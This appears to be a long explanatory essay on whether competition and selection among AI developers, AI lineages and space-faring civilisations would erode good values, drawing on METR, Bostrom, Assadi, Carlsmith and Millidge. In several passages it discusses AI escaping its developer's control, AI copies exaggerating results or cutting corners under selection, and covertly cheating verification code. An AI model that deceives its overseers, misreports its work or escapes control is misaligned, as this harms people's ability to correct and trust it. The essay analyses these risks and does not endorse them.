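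A single increase in speed does not prove that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to believe. He is less sure about the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could still slow them later. He concludes that AI will automate AI research sooner than he expected, but he is only moderately more confident than before that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

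AI judgement could also be a bottleneck. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. An AI that writes excellent code but chooses poor research projects would still depend on people to choose them.

It is unclear whether any developer is pulling away from the others. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated a speed-up of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. This could mean that Anthropic is gaining on the rest, but Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

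METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in the assessment that METR had found most informative, and described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". At least one leading developer therefore already tries to slow the spread of what it knows, which is relevant to Davidson's question about copying. But Anthropic also sells access to its models, which is one of the ways Davidson expects knowledge to leak.

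### Which values help someone win?

A head start can decide the race between two sides with identical values. Real rivals will also differ in their values, and accelerating growth magnifies the effects of those differences. Suppose two developers start level, and one grows a tenth more slowly because it spends time checking that its AI is safe. By the time the careless developer has grown 100-fold, the careful one has grown 63-fold under exponential growth, but only ninefold under accelerating growth. Selection can therefore strongly affect who wins, even if the race lasts only a few years.

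A developer with a lead can take some extra care without falling behind. Under the same equation, a developer that starts 10 per cent ahead can give up about 9 per cent of its growth rate and still finish level with its rival. Or it can pause once, for slightly less time than its rival lags behind, and stay ahead. To do either safely, it has to know how large its lead is, which is difficult when rivals keep their best results secret.

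Countries face similar pressures. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if any country waived its planning rules and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry. They also worry that authoritarian states could outgrow democracies, because they may save more of their income or be more willing to ignore environmental regulations. A government could pull ahead in these ways just by caring less about the damage fast growth does, even if it wanted nothing bad for the distant future.

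Davidson's argument also includes a preference for being ahead. To stop others from copying its technology, a country has to turn down profitable sales, which makes it poorer today but increases its share of future output. A government that wants its people to be rich would probably make the sales, while one that wants to dominate would refuse them. Forethought gives the example of a small group that seizes power in a coup and uses obedient AIs to run the government and the economy. Such a group could coordinate an effort to outgrow the rest of the world better than a democracy, and might want to do so for its own sake.

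Carelessness can also make a developer lose the race, for instance if its badly tested AI causes an accident that shuts it down. Sytsma's model leaves this out because it assumes AI systems work reliably and stay under control. But an AI might escape its developer's control and still win. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 95 per cent chance of building an AI with the aims it intended, and a careless one has a 60 per cent chance. If each wins half the time, the winning AI has the aims its developer intended in 78 per cent of cases. If the careless developer wins three times out of four, this falls to 69 per cent.

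Developers may also find it hard to tell when to slow down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer in a close race has a strong reason to interpret unclear evidence in its own favour.

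A winner may have no rival left to correct a mistake in its values, but it would have time to think, which no one had during the competition. Based on Ord's figure for a billion-year delay, a thousand years of reflection would put only about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. An AI that was willing to stop, think and accept correction after winning could therefore repair many errors in its original aims, but one that was certain of its aims would make those errors permanent.

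### Could selection resume inside the winner?

The winner may be a coalition, which can later split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world's output. If 51 of them form a trading bloc, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, only two people would be left after seven rounds. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc.

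Davidson suggests several reasons why a coalition might go ahead anyway. Its members might accept the risk, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology might hold the members together, or that the winner might be a single country whose government could stop any group from breaking away. The danger also depends on growth still accelerating. Once the winner has reached the limits of its technology and resources, a faction with 51 per cent can no longer outgrow the other 49 per cent just by refusing to trade.

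Even a single AI could bring selection back among its own copies. If it gave more computing power each month to whichever copies had produced the most, it would recreate the data centre in which B slowly replaced A. Copies that exaggerated their results or cut corners might then spread, although the AI as a whole wanted neither. But a winner with no close rivals could counter this by restarting its copies from a saved version. It would lose what they had learned, a loss that might make a developer in a close race fall behind. The strength of selection inside the winner would therefore depend largely on how it chose to share out resources.

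This control weakens with distance, since a far-off colony could change for thousands of years before news of it reached home. If a winner settled a billion star systems and one in a million developed values that favoured faster expansion, about a thousand systems would have them. Most of these would be surrounded by other settled systems, and could take little from them if defenders had the advantage. But a colony that changed early, while still at the frontier, could claim a great deal of empty space before the others caught up.

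## What could stop or limit the selection?

A winner may be unable to stop selection among its distant colonies, and if there is no winner, selection may be impossible to stop anywhere. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He argues that a world government, strong cooperation among independent powers, or a strong defence advantage could in principle prevent one.

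### How farming spread

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. A band that rejected farming could keep its way of life only until farmers arrived. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

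In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi admits that no first-hand accounts survive of the first farmers' reasons. He also says that what matters is whether people would have chosen the outcome beforehand. If competition produced minds that loved only work, they might be content with their world, but that would not mean anyone had chosen it.

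Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one that nobody chose, so it could still turn out well. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied counts as chosen. So do markets and elections, if people set them up on purpose.

Competition seems weaker than this in modern life, where societies are free to keep policies that put them at a disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and would reduce the cost of pollution. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. People live far above subsistence because economies have grown faster than populations, but that cannot continue forever if fixed resources can yield only so much wealth. Technology has also changed too quickly for the most competitive practices at any one stage to spread fully. If technology stops improving, they will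 have time to do so.

### The chance that nothing prevents it

A world government could forbid practices that help their users compete but harm everyone in the long run. It might form by consent or by conquest, perhaps after one country had outgrown the rest. Human societies have grown from small bands into superpowers, which suggests that a world government may come next, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, and Assadi points out that even a million years would be a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

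Cooperation can work without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved to the next spot every day, and they enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also agreed to limit the gases that damage the ozone layer.

Assadi gives the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a possible example of a defence advantage. Some hunter-gatherers there kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

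If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three are missing, its probability has a lower limit:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defence advantage, given neither of the others)

The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. Assadi does not argue for particular numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three has an overall chance of 50 per cent of being missing. The result then depends heavily on how they are related:

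| Assumption | No world government | No cooperation, given that | No defence advantage, given both | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Tend to fail together | 50% | 70% | 60% | 21% |
| Defence tends to hold when the others fail | 50% | 70% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Always fail together | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

World government and cooperation both depend on trust, so a world too suspicious for one is probably too suspicious for the other. But a world that nobody has managed to unite may be more likely to have strong defences, because they make conquest harder.

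Assadi adds that the figure should be lower if humanity might first die out or lose power to uncontrolled AI. With a 20 per cent chance of that, the 21 per cent in the table becomes about 17 per cent.

He concludes that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident that at least one of the three will exist. This is right, but moderate confidence in each can be enough to make someone very confident that at least one will. If each had a 78 per cent chance of existing when the ones before it were missing, the chance that all three were missing would be only about 1 per cent, and this is the lower limit on the chance of an evolutionary future.

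The calculation also assumes that unrestrained competition always produces an outcome almost nobody wanted. But if most value systems can grow at nearly the same speed, competition might leave their starting shares roughly intact. Someone who gave this a 50% chance would have to halve every figure in the last column.

### When holding is cheaper than seizing

If defenders have a strong enough advantage over attackers, no group needs to govern the others. A group can use its galaxy for happy lives without losing it to a faster-growing neighbour.

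Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe because a civilisation that can turn matter into energy can also waste it. Suppose conquering a galaxy uses up a tenth of a galaxy's resources. If the defenders can destroy 95 per cent of what they have before they fall, the invader ends up with fewer resources than it started with.

Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. An invader that just wants to destroy a rival would not mind if the defenders burned their resources. A locust that needs material to keep growing would gain nothing from this, but one that wants resources burned as fast as possible might be satisfied.

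The threat is also more believable from defenders who will lose everything anyway, because they have no reason to leave anything behind. But if the invader promises to spare some of them, they have something to lose by carrying out the threat, much like player A in the button game.

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues from physics that defenders have the advantage, though he warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points. Wiblin, in *War in space*, explains the analysis using two civilisations that each fill a galaxy, with the galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. An attacker with a laser sees every target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could still hit a planet, because its orbit is predictable. But by the time the beam arrived, a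 habitat that moved unpredictably at one kilometre per second could be anywhere within about 17 light-years of where the attacker last saw it.

A projectile can steer towards its target, but it gives more warning. At 0.9 times the speed of light, it would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defenders would only need to push it off course by more than it could correct. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge explains that invasion ships have the further weakness of having to carry fuel to brake on arrival, so they take far more energy to launch than projectiles of the same final mass.

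Only a civilisation that has spread out and prepared has this protection. People who all live on one planet have almost none of it, and much of the competition between AI systems may happen before anyone leaves the solar system. Scattered habitats may also use energy less efficiently than large structures around stars.

Gwern takes the opposite view in *Colder Wars*, arguing that the threat of retaliation will not keep the peace in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Another argument, from military theory, is that space removes much of the advantage that defenders on Earth get from concealment, fortifications and nearby supplies. These views are easier to accept for a war around one star, where targets are close and easy to find, than for a war between galaxies.

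Ryan Greenblatt, who writes about risks from AI, was the commenter on Carlsmith's talk who gave defence about an 80 per cent chance of having the advantage. His estimate that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value fits the assumption that locusts ruin everything if defence is weak and nothing if it is strong. But a defence advantage protects only what someone has already claimed. If locusts took a tenth of everything even when defence was strong, by reaching unclaimed galaxies first, the expected loss would be 28 per cent. If they instead ruined half of everything when defence was weak and nothing when it was strong, the expected loss would be 10 per cent.

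Carlsmith doubts such confidence in defence, and worried in the talk that if it were misplaced, good agents would have to keep building weapons against locusts, which might enjoy the arms race. Greenblatt agrees that the world needs serious precautions if defence is weak, or while nobody knows whether it is. The two disagree much more about how likely defence is to work than about what to do now.

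Even strong defences would not help against vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 40 per cent chance that someone could cause it, in which case an agent with few resources could destroy everyone else's. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a disaster like this is almost inevitable in a settled galaxy without very widespread and effective government, because so many independent groups could cause it. For example, if a billion settlements each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing it each year, the chance that at least one would do so within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent.

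A defence advantage also protects cruel regimes. A reader of Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* pointed out that if a distant colony began to cause terrible suffering, nobody could fight a just war to end it. Any rules against causing such suffering would have to be in place before the colonists left.

### A power that changes what is rewarded

Bostrom doubts that markets and property rights alone would protect good lives. Agents that became very powerful might steal what others owned, and the owners' values might change over time. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want happy beings to exist in the distant future, but each can see that one person's contribution makes almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else.

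He also rejects trying to prevent every dangerous type from arising, because that might require a society in which nobody could experiment or change. He would rather use taxes and subsidies to change what competition rewards. In the data centre where copies of B earn 10 per cent more than copies of A, a tax of just over 9 per cent on B's earnings would stop B's share from growing, and a higher tax would make it shrink. Nobody would have to delete B, and the money could pay for the things that A values.

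Bostrom thinks most agents that do not care about good lives could be left alone. The dangerous ones reduce the room for good lives. Robots that own property but feel nothing might even be helpful, if they produced more than they took.

The tax puts a data centre at a disadvantage if it has a competitor without one. Suppose a second data centre is the same size, has no tax and runs only B, while the first uses its tax to keep A on nine tenths of its servers. The second earns about 9 per cent more per server each month. If the two compete for the same supply of servers, the second will be nearly three times as large as the first after a year. Bostrom adds that a power that foresaw this might abandon its policy before losing anything. This is why he thinks only a singleton could control evolution.

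A singleton could allow new ways of living and intervene only when one of them threatened its basic laws. Bostrom suggests that it could enforce those laws over cosmic distances by giving every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey them. One of the laws would require the colonisers' descendants to have the same desire. As technology improved, the colonisers would have to check their descendants more strictly, so that the chance of disobedience approached zero.

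The chance that colonisers go wrong would have to fall quickly enough from one generation to the next. Suppose a line of colonisers has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in the first generation, half that chance in the second, a third of it in the third and so on. The total risk reaches about 9 per cent after 10,000 generations, and the line is certain to go wrong eventually. If the chance instead falls to a quarter of its initial value in the second generation, a ninth in the third and so on, the total risk never exceeds 1.7 per cent. The danger is greater if lines split into many. The singleton would depend on very reliable alignment, because it could not send police in time.

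### Agreements that AI systems would keep

Independent powers would also need reliable AI to keep their agreements. To show why such agreements are hard to keep, Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the first country would then be stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

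One remedy is for each side to deposit money that it loses if it breaks the agreement. Another, which Assadi takes from Bostrom and Shulman, is a "treaty bot", a robot that the parties build together to enforce their agreement. AI assistants might also help leaders foresee the results of a failed negotiation. Assadi suggests that better foresight might have prevented the First World War, because the German, Russian and Austrian leaders expected a limited conflict.

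Assadi is not convinced that advanced AI systems will cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code, as some writers expect. If those systems resemble today's neural networks, he says, their code may be little easier for them to read or change than our brains are for us.

Building a machine jointly with an adversary is also risky. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for checking that two countries were dismantling their nuclear weapons. The code had to look legitimate to expert readers but secretly let one country cheat. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a real weapon.

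Alignment in the usual sense would not solve this problem, because an AI that faithfully serves one country might help that country cheat. A treaty bot must be aligned with the treaty, and each party must be able to verify this for itself. Methods that let a developer trust its own AI are a necessary start, but rivals will not accept the developer's assurance alone.

Alignment could also make the parties easier to satisfy. Assadi describes an argument that richer people have less reason to fight, because each additional dollar means less to them. The argument depends on human psychology, and an AI trying to maximize paper clips would never have enough. AIs that faithfully represented ordinary people might therefore accept a peaceful division more readily than AIs with unintended goals.

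### Why locusts cannot be bargained out of expansion

Carlsmith is optimistic that rivals can agree to avoid waste that none of them wants. Someone who wants happy people and someone who wants paper clips would both be glad to stop burning galaxies just to travel slightly faster. A locust, which values burning and expanding for their own sake, would refuse.

A deal usually works by giving each side something it values more than what it gives up. The paper clip maker might leave a galaxy untouched in return for a guaranteed supply of paper clips from elsewhere. A locust has no use for paper clips, art or a safe retirement. It might stay out of one galaxy in return for two others, or accept 72 per cent of a disputed galaxy without a fight, but it would still be expanding. Others can bargain with it over where it grows and how much it destroys, but only force, or the threat of force, can stop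 it.

One questioner suggested allowing every value system except locust values. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be smaller if only a narrow range of values had such an advantage, but he thought people would first have to examine all the other possible advantages. Locust values also come in degrees, so people would have to choose a cutoff for any ban.

A rule against locust values would also be hard to enforce. A locust and a patient Eudaimonian behave alike during a race, so the authorities would have to inspect their minds to tell them apart. Limits on behaviour, such as a tax on expansion, avoid this problem, but they slow the Eudaimonian as much as the locust, so they work only if nobody can escape them.

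### What control could cost

Carlsmith considers limits such as bans on creating locusts and caps on space settlement, reproduction, technology and military power. He finds them frightening, and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous rival could also silence every critic. Even without tyranny, it could become as incompetent and resistant to change as an old monopoly.

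Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone. It might even prefer to stagnate, because a ruler who forbids all change does not have to work out which changes are dangerous. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi also cites Hanson's worry that a government with no competitors may decay as it ages. Selection would start again if such a government collapsed.

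Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least when it involves locust-like values. When a questioner compared this to how liberal democracies restrain capitalism, he said his view was not far from that, and that the truth is sometimes "kind of boring". His position is reasonable, but whether it would work depends on details nobody has worked out. As he points out, people who call for more control usually imagine their favourite version of it, and they may get a different one.

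Assadi thinks encouraging cooperation among independent powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. He also doubts that anyone can do much about the problem, because the more strongly competition shapes history, the less any deliberate effort is likely to change it.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone large-scale space settlement until it had the technology to stay stable. Waiting a thousand years would put very few galaxies out of reach. Without a singleton, multiple powers would need an agreement even to wait, and any one of them could gain by launching early.

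## What would survive if competition never ended?

Selection can continue even after all the matter within reach has an owner, unless someone stops it. Owners can still replace one kind of AI with another, as the data centre's owner does each month when A and B compete for servers. The limit of about 170 doublings then no longer protects slower-growing values, because even a tiny growth advantage becomes decisive over enough generations.

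Some people expect almost nothing of worth to survive endless competition, while others point out that competition produced human beings. Their disagreement involves three claims: that many value systems would coexist, that these would resemble human ones, and that the resulting world would be good. Many value systems could coexist without any of them resembling ours, and values much like ours could still produce a bad world.

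### Minds that outsource themselves

Bostrom describes two ways competition could remove everything people care about, even while its products became more complex and intelligent. He wants to weaken people's confidence that evolution tends towards better things, and does not predict that either will happen.

The first scenario starts with emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain. Some of them make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to separate the parts of these minds and connect them to parts of others. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. Emulations begin to buy skills they used to have. One hires an arithmetic module to do its accounts, another a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually some hire an executive module to examine their goals and manage their lives. An emulation that insists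 on thinking for itself may enjoy the work, as someone who grows their own vegetables might, but it is less efficient than its rivals and gradually loses out to them.

Buyers who each make a sensible purchase, with no intention of abolishing conscious minds, could together create an economy of modules, and of vast groups of modules, in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom compares these to corporations and pieces of code. Most people think that a corporation has no feelings beyond those of the people in it, and that erasing a piece of code harms nobody. A society made up entirely of such things could be enormously rich and have no one to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, provided that the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

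The scenario assumes that minds work more efficiently when split into separate modules. Bostrom accepts that a language module might work well only with a mathematics module made to fit it, in which case the best bundle might be about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect this once modules can be copied at will and can exchange large amounts of data. The scenario also assumes that the efficient modules would not be conscious, but nobody knows enough about consciousness to say whether that is true.

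Bacteria can also come to rely on their surroundings for chemicals they once made themselves. In *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, D'Souza and Kost (2016) grew eight populations of *E. coli* for 2,000 generations with a supply of all 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Six of the populations came to include bacteria that could no longer make some amino acids, and on average these bacteria had lost the ability to make ten. They outcompeted their ancestor when amino acids were supplied and did worse when they were not. Such bacteria also appeared in three of eight populations that had no supply, probably because they could take what they needed from their neighbours. By the end, though, the dependent bacteria made up at most 7.5 per cent of any population, so they had spread without displacing the bacteria that could make all 20 amino acids.

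### Work without play

In Bostrom's second scenario, minds stay conscious but no longer do anything that makes being conscious worthwhile. Humour, friendship, art, sport and parenting helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least did not prevent it. In a future economy, the fittest worker might be one that does only dull, repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

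Life today is a poor guide to whether this could happen, because people are not adapted to the world they live in. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could, and few men do. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman, but most people in rich countries have far fewer than they could support. Emulations could copy themselves in moments. If some wanted to do so without limit, no welfare system could guarantee everyone an income, and an emulation that took an afternoon off might not survive.

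However, people danced and told jokes in the Stone Age, when they were much poorer and life was much harder. Biologists explain some of this behaviour as a signal that is hard to fake. A peacock's huge tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens evolved to find it attractive. Similarly, a good joke may be evidence of a quick mind. If future minds also need to impress one another, they might keep music and humour.

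Bostrom doubts that extravagant displays would survive. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to attract. They might also be able to prove their worth using fewer resources. A bank considering a loan asks for financial records and pays little attention to the customer's watch, and an auditor could similarly inspect a digital mind directly. Even if extravagant display persisted, it might not be worth having. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, held ceremonies at which rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own property.

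The point about auditors is the strongest of these, because software is easier to inspect than a brain. But auditors can certify only what somebody knows how to measure, and the best evidence of originality may still be an original piece of work. Competition could therefore preserve some art, though not necessarily anyone's enjoyment of it.

### When being common is a disadvantage

Millidge (2026) argues the other side in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the text of a keynote he gave in December 2025. He starts with plankton, which come in a great many kinds even though they compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. If competition destroyed variety, one super-plankton should have eliminated the rest long ago. He says many kinds survive because improving any one ability brings diminishing returns, a creature with limited energy cannot be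 good at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others.

He thinks these lead to frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, give the example of an orchid that has either yellow or purple flowers and offers its pollinators no nectar. The pollinators learn to associate the more common colour with a lack of nectar, so plants of the rarer colour do better until they become common too.

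The same thing could happen in the data centre. Until now, a copy of B has earned 10 per cent more than a copy of A, however many copies there were. Suppose instead that B is good at a kind of work for which demand is limited. If p is B's share of the servers, let each copy of B earn 1.1 − 0.2p times as much as a copy of A:

| B's share of the servers | Earnings of a copy of B compared with a copy of A |
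|---|---|
| 10% | 8% more |
| 30% | 4% more |
| 50% | The same |
| 70% | 4% less |
| 90% | 8% less |

If B starts with 100 of the 1,000 servers, it has about 440 after four years, whereas with a constant 10 per cent advantage it would have about 915. B keeps approaching half the servers but never passes it. If it started with 900, it would shrink towards half. A third lineage with its own speciality could establish itself in the same way, and all three would then coexist.

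This works only if B's advantage disappears before B has replaced all its rivals. If a copy of B earned 30 per cent more when B was rare and still earned 10 per cent more when B was common, B would win. Christie and McNickle state the general rule that a type that is always fitter than its rival will outcompete it. They also point out that finding several types together does not prove that they will stay together, because one may be slowly replacing the others. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* adds that other things can also maintain variety, such as differences between habitats.

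A bigger problem for Millidge's argument is that the example protects B's speciality but not necessarily its values. A keeps half of the servers only because B's copies cannot do A's work as well. If they could learn it, B's lineage could do both jobs, and both kinds of worker would have B's values. Rarity can also be an advantage in itself. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* describes predators that learn to look for the most common kind of prey, and hackers might similarly concentrate on the most common AI. But a lineage could protect itself by varying its software without changing its goals.

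Several value systems would coexist for this reason only if each suited a different role. For example, an honest lineage might do best in work that depends on trust, and a dishonest one where there are many trusting partners to exploit. This seems possible, but nature's variety is much better evidence that many ways of getting resources can coexist than that many ultimate goals can.

### How competition could produce kindness

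Millidge goes further and argues that human values came from competition. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone, so selection favours whatever holds groups together. Affection makes people help their friends, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Play and curiosity help them learn. He sees similar drives in many other mammals. Human cultures have developed these drives into ideas such as duty, justice and charity, which each generation teaches to the next. A society of competing AIs might develop similar values, because it would face some of the same problems.

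He also rejects the idea that values are safer when competition weakens. He says that traits drift without selection, and that most of the directions they can drift in are bad even by the standards of those whose traits are drifting.

Millidge does not think that cooperative values evolve everywhere. He lists conditions that favour them, and several reasons why AIs may not meet those conditions:

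| Condition | Why it favours cooperative values | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can band together against a bully | One AI may become stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from trade | Both sides do better by dealing than by fighting | AIs that each care about only one thing may have little to offer one another |
| Opportunities to cheat | Many values exist to prevent cheating | AIs that can read one another's thoughts may not need those values |
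| Memory and reputation | A cheat loses future partners | AIs may remember more, which would help |
| Good communication | Partners can make plans and settle disputes | AIs may communicate so well that they merge, leaving no separate partners |
| Limited computation | Agents rely on general rules, such as a rule against stealing | AIs may calculate in each case whether stealing pays |

An example shows why memory and computation matter. Suppose two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the victim gets nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. A trader who has been cheated never trusts that partner again, so both cheat in every later deal. If d is the chance after each deal that the two will meet again, honesty with an honest partner is worth 3/(1 − d) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Honesty is worth more when d is above one half.

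People can seldom work out how likely they are to meet someone again, so they learn not to cheat anyone. An AI that could work it out would deal honestly with a partner if the chance of meeting again was 60 per cent, and cheat if it was 40 per cent. A good reputation system would make cheating less worthwhile, since other traders would hear about it. The AI might then always behave honestly, but it would not value honesty.

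Millidge notes that an AI could be more powerful than any single rival without being more powerful than all of them together. An AI with a fifth of the world's resources, for example, might still lose to an alliance. He thinks AIs might cooperate much better than people, because they could exchange thoughts directly, inspect one another for deceit and remember a betrayal for centuries.

### From plankton and mammals to AI

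Plankton offer some support for both Bostrom's first scenario and Millidge's argument. *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny bacterium, does most of the photosynthesis in the nutrient-poor parts of the tropical oceans. According to *How mutualisms arise in phytoplankton communities*, it has the smallest genome of any free-living photosynthetic organism, with about 1,700 genes in some strains. It has lost the gene for an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, which is poisonous to it. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* reports that its competitors help remove the poison from the water.

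Biologists explain such losses with the Black Queen Hypothesis. If a function burdens the organism performing it but its benefits leak out to neighbours, the neighbours gain by no longer performing it themselves. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* explains that this gain disappears once too few organisms still perform the function, so some always keep it. Organisms can come to depend on one another in a way that looks like cooperation, though *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus* notes that they need not be related or return favours.

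If AI minds evolved similarly, some of them would stay conscious as long as consciousness did something useful that the others could not easily do without. If consciousness did nothing useful, or if an unconscious module could do the same thing with fewer resources, this process would not preserve it.

The evidence from mammals is also weaker than it looks. Dogs and people are both affectionate partly because they inherited affection from common ancestors, so they are not independent examples of competition producing it. Where cooperation evolved separately, it can be very unlike friendship. The cells in a human body cooperate far more closely than any group of people, but they do so without affection. Millidge himself suggests that AIs might join into "super-minds" with highly specialised parts, as single cells once joined to form animals. This is close to Bostrom's economy of modules, although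 Millidge finds the prospect exciting and Bostrom does not. Which of them is right depends mainly on whether the parts, or the whole, would be conscious.

In the online discussion of *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, a version of the same talk, one reader argued that Millidge had confused being useful with being best. The reader recalled a dispute between the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI that wanted to get better at compressing what it observed would do science and make art, since both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could do much better by building devices that produced encrypted strings of zeros and then revealed the key. Similarly, friendship may make an agent more competitive than having no way to cooperate, but something quite different may make it more competitive still.

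The same reader distinguished caring about a friend from cooperating because it is useful. Children learn to ask their parents for lifts, and stop as soon as they can drive. An AI that had only learned that loyalty was useful would likewise drop it once it stopped being useful. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI cooperation would preserve friendship.

If AIs can inspect one another's minds, selection could favour real loyalty, because an ally that would never betray its partners is worth more than one that is always calculating. But a binding promise might work equally well without affection. Bostrom considers such promises, and suggests that agents who value good lives, though less efficient than their rivals, might bargain for a place in a winning alliance whose members could never change sides. They would then be permanently safe, but only because the alliance had ended the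 competition.

Even real friendship among AIs might not include people. The defence of Millidge's argument in the discussion was modest: competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but not reliably, and the AIs' cooperation need not involve humans. Another reader pointed out that people have mostly been good to others of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

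### What a fully competitive world might contain

A stable mixture of types can include bad ones. Among coho salmon, large males fight for the chance to fertilise eggs, while small males hide behind rocks and sneak in. The small males do well while they are rare, but less well as they become common, because they get in one another's way. *The evolution of personality disorders* mentions a proposal that the same process keeps psychopathic individuals at a steady level below 3 or 4 per cent in many social species, including humans.

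Such mixtures can also leave everyone worse off. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* describes an experiment in which cheats and cooperators still coexisted in all but one of the low-relatedness lines after 41 transfers to fresh cultures. The mixed cultures produced less than the more productive type did alone.

A world could also have many of the outward signs of a good society without containing anyone who could benefit from it. A reader of Millidge's talk observed that corporations have reputations, keep agreements and form alliances, but that a world of only corporations would be dead.

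Carlsmith asked in his talk which good things are tied so closely to competence that they might survive even in a world of locusts. Locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit rivals, so their world would probably contain a lot of intelligence and knowledge. One questioner objected that they might just release a mindless blight in every galaxy. Carlsmith replied that clever rivals would probably beat the blight, though he accepted that locusts need not always be intelligent.

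Carlsmith thinks consciousness has a reasonable chance of surviving, because it may come with any mind that can form a picture of itself and the world. He is less hopeful about pleasure. It might come with getting what one wants, and locusts would want things, but that connection is uncertain. Some people hope that beauty comes from things working well, as in a running gazelle, but Carlsmith replies that missiles work well and are not very beautiful. Cooperation between equals could last because it is useful. There is much less reason to expect kindness to the weak to last, since they have little to offer in return.

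His general worry is that when two things merely tend to go together, strong selection for one will separate them. Suppose that 99 of every 100 designs for a fast mind are conscious. If the fastest design is the one that isn't, and it keeps its advantage as it becomes common, endless selection will eventually fill the world with it, even though most fast designs are conscious.

Carlsmith suspects that a locust world might be about as good as nature is now, which some people see as partly good and partly bad and others as mostly bad. It would also still have wars. He thinks nobody should simply let such a world happen, because it is plausible enough that it would be terrible.

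Competition may sometimes protect people's welfare. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk in which Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can reach a stable outcome in which citizens still live well. His conditions include cases with only two competing states, so the result may not apply to a world with many AI lineages.

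### Learning to accept different values

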